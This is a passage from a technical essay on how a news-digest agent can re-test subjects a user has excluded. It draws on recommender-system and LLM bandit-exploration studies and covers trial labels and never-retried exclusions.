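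Splitting the catalogue can distort results, however. In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), viewers with a thinned catalogue finished 19% fewer exploratory stories than viewers who had access to 70% of creators, and watched slightly more established content. At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues instead compared users who saw no new content with users who did, and randomly removed an equal amount of content from the second group's catalogue so that both catalogues were the same size. New content increased successful sessions, and this benefit grew from 2024 to 2025 by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere.

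Not all of that growth came from exploration. Pinterest also corrected its models' bias against new content, which Gudmundsson and colleagues say reduces the need to explore. On one part of the site, giving the ranking model better information increased engagement with little-known content by 18.5%, while adding the simple UCB bonus increased it by 3.1%. Likewise, before a developer gives up places in a digest to trials, they should stop the agent from treating its own omissions as evidence.

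These benefits depend on having many users. When one person tries a new video, the platform learns whether to show it to millions of others. In the digest, the analyst bears the whole burden of a trial, and the agent learns only about the analyst. The platform studies suggest that short tests can miss the benefits of exploration, but they don't show how large those benefits would be for one person.

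### Do language models explore when told to?

Telling the agent to try excluded subjects now and then may not make it do so reliably. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* using five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and the model learned only about the button it pressed. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in more than 60% of runs.

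Only one setup in the study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues worked well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often the model had pressed each button and that button's average reward. The same setup failed when the model got the full list of past rounds instead of the summary. So a digest agent should get a table with entries such as "parking: surfaced three, kept one", which a program can compile from the log. But the researchers warn that such averages help less when a model has tried each option only a few times, as in a weekly digest.

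Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that the largest of Google's Gemma 2 models they tested tried 65% of the options in 50 rounds when it had ten to choose from, but only 45% when it had 20. The models reasoned correctly 87% of the time, yet in 64% of those cases they still chose the option that had done best so far. Training the models on such tasks made them explore more, but still not optimally.

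Small models can explore poorly even when exploring is their only task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents were left to explore an environment freely. On average, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 22.2% of the checkpoints and Qwen3-4B reached 28.5%, and such models often got stuck in loops or stopped early. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks lowered its figure to 18.8%. However, this test measured how well agents visit new places, which is different from going back to something that has already failed.

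Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, show why subject names can mislead even a fairly recent model. They gave models three options with fixed payoffs, changed only the names, and scored the choices from 0 (always the best option) to 1 (always the worst). With meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB. When the task was to recommend clothes and the names made the worst option sound best, its score rose to 0.56, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.16 to 0.86. Each result comes from only ten runs.

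A warning about misleading names, together with the words "Make sure to explore", led the models to try more options. This usually helped when the names were misleading and hurt when they were accurate, but the size of the effect varied widely. Every option in a digest has a meaningful name, so a model may assume that a transport analyst cares about electric cars and not parking. A rule such as "Leave out parking" would reinforce that assumption.

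Raising the temperature is no substitute for targeted exploration. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Gemini 2.5 chose the better option 65% of the time at the highest temperature setting, down from 98%. It switched options more often, but not when switching would have been most informative.

A program outside the model should therefore decide which excluded subject to try and when. The model can label the stories, propose new subjects and write the paragraphs. The program should give the model the trial story without the rule against its subject, check that the story is in the draft, and record why it was included. Even a model that explores well would have to do so reliably every Monday for years, and a few lines of code can do that with very little compute.

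### Annoyance and bad trials

Users seem to tolerate a little exploration. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, a study with more than 600 people, adding some exploratory items to a list of recommendations had little effect on satisfaction, but the effect did not grow in proportion to the number of items. For the digest, one exploratory item in every ten is probably a safe start. If the analyst complains, the operator can include exploratory items only every other week, which halves the number of trials.

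The analyst may be more annoyed by parking news if they have just cut some and think the agent ignored their edit. A label such as "Trial: you haven't seen parking news since March" would explain why the item is there. It would also warn an analyst who forwards the digest to colleagues. The label might make the analyst more or less likely to keep the item, so the agent should record which items had one.

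A bad trial item can do lasting harm if it teaches the agent that the user doesn't want a subject. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that exploratory items often don't match the user's interests. If the agent tests an analyst's interest in parking with a dull story from a poor source, the analyst may cut it even though they want parking news. Suppose the analyst would cut such a story 60% of the time if they wanted parking news and 90% of the time if they didn't. The cut should then multiply the odds that parking is unwanted by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, instead of the usual 3.

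It is better to wait for a good story before testing a subject. Pinterest gives an exploration bonus only to search results that are relevant enough, and scales the bonus by relevance. The digest agent could similarly skip parking until it finds a substantial story, and test another subject in the meantime. It has to judge the story's quality without reading the stored preferences, or it may never find a parking story good enough.

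### Exclusions the agent must never retry

The agent should not test some exclusions even once. The transport authority's lawyers may have barred material about a pending case from the digest. The analyst may have asked not to see stories about a crash that injured a friend. A security team may have ruled out details of a flaw in the ticketing system. The agent doesn't need a trial to find out whether these exclusions still apply, because the person who set one can say if they change their mind.

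A program should remove such items from the candidate pool before any exploration method runs, so that no bonus or random draw can bring them back. Pinterest similarly removes content that violates its policies before it selects what to explore. Before a model summarizes a user's interests, the video platform studied by Wang and colleagues removes videos that the user has reported. It also filters out sensitive interests that the model suggests.

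The agent should create a hard exclusion only when someone has stated it in words. If it inferred exclusions from cuts, a misread cut could hide a subject forever, because no trial would correct the mistake. When a series of cuts might have a painful personal reason, the agent can ask once, tactfully, instead of running a trial.

Hard exclusions should be narrow, covering one court case or one crash rather than all legal or accident news. The agent should leave personal exclusions off the quarterly list, since regular reminders could defeat their purpose, but the analyst should still be able to find and delete them in the agent's memory. Legal and security exclusions need a named reviewer, because the analyst may not be allowed to lift them.

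### Which remedies to use

| Remedy | Does it carry over? | What to change, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved place | Yes | Take subjects in turn and protect restored ones from the next cut |
| List of exclusions to tick | Yes | Show recent headlines and leave out personal exclusions |
| Removing hard exclusions before exploring | Yes | Accept only exclusions that someone has stated in words |
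| Thompson sampling | With changes | Start from a typical keep rate and set a maximum gap between trials |
| Upper confidence bounds | With changes | Reduce the bonus and set a maximum gap, since small settings matter a great deal |
| Apple-tasting schedule | With changes | Keep the growing gaps but limit trials to one place a week |
| Growing candidate pool | With changes | Add subjects as well as stories |
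| Diversity re-ranking | Only for variety within a draft | It cannot bring back an excluded subject |
| Learning from other users' trials | No | The digest has one user |
| Telling the model to explore | No | The effect is unreliable, so a program should choose the trials |
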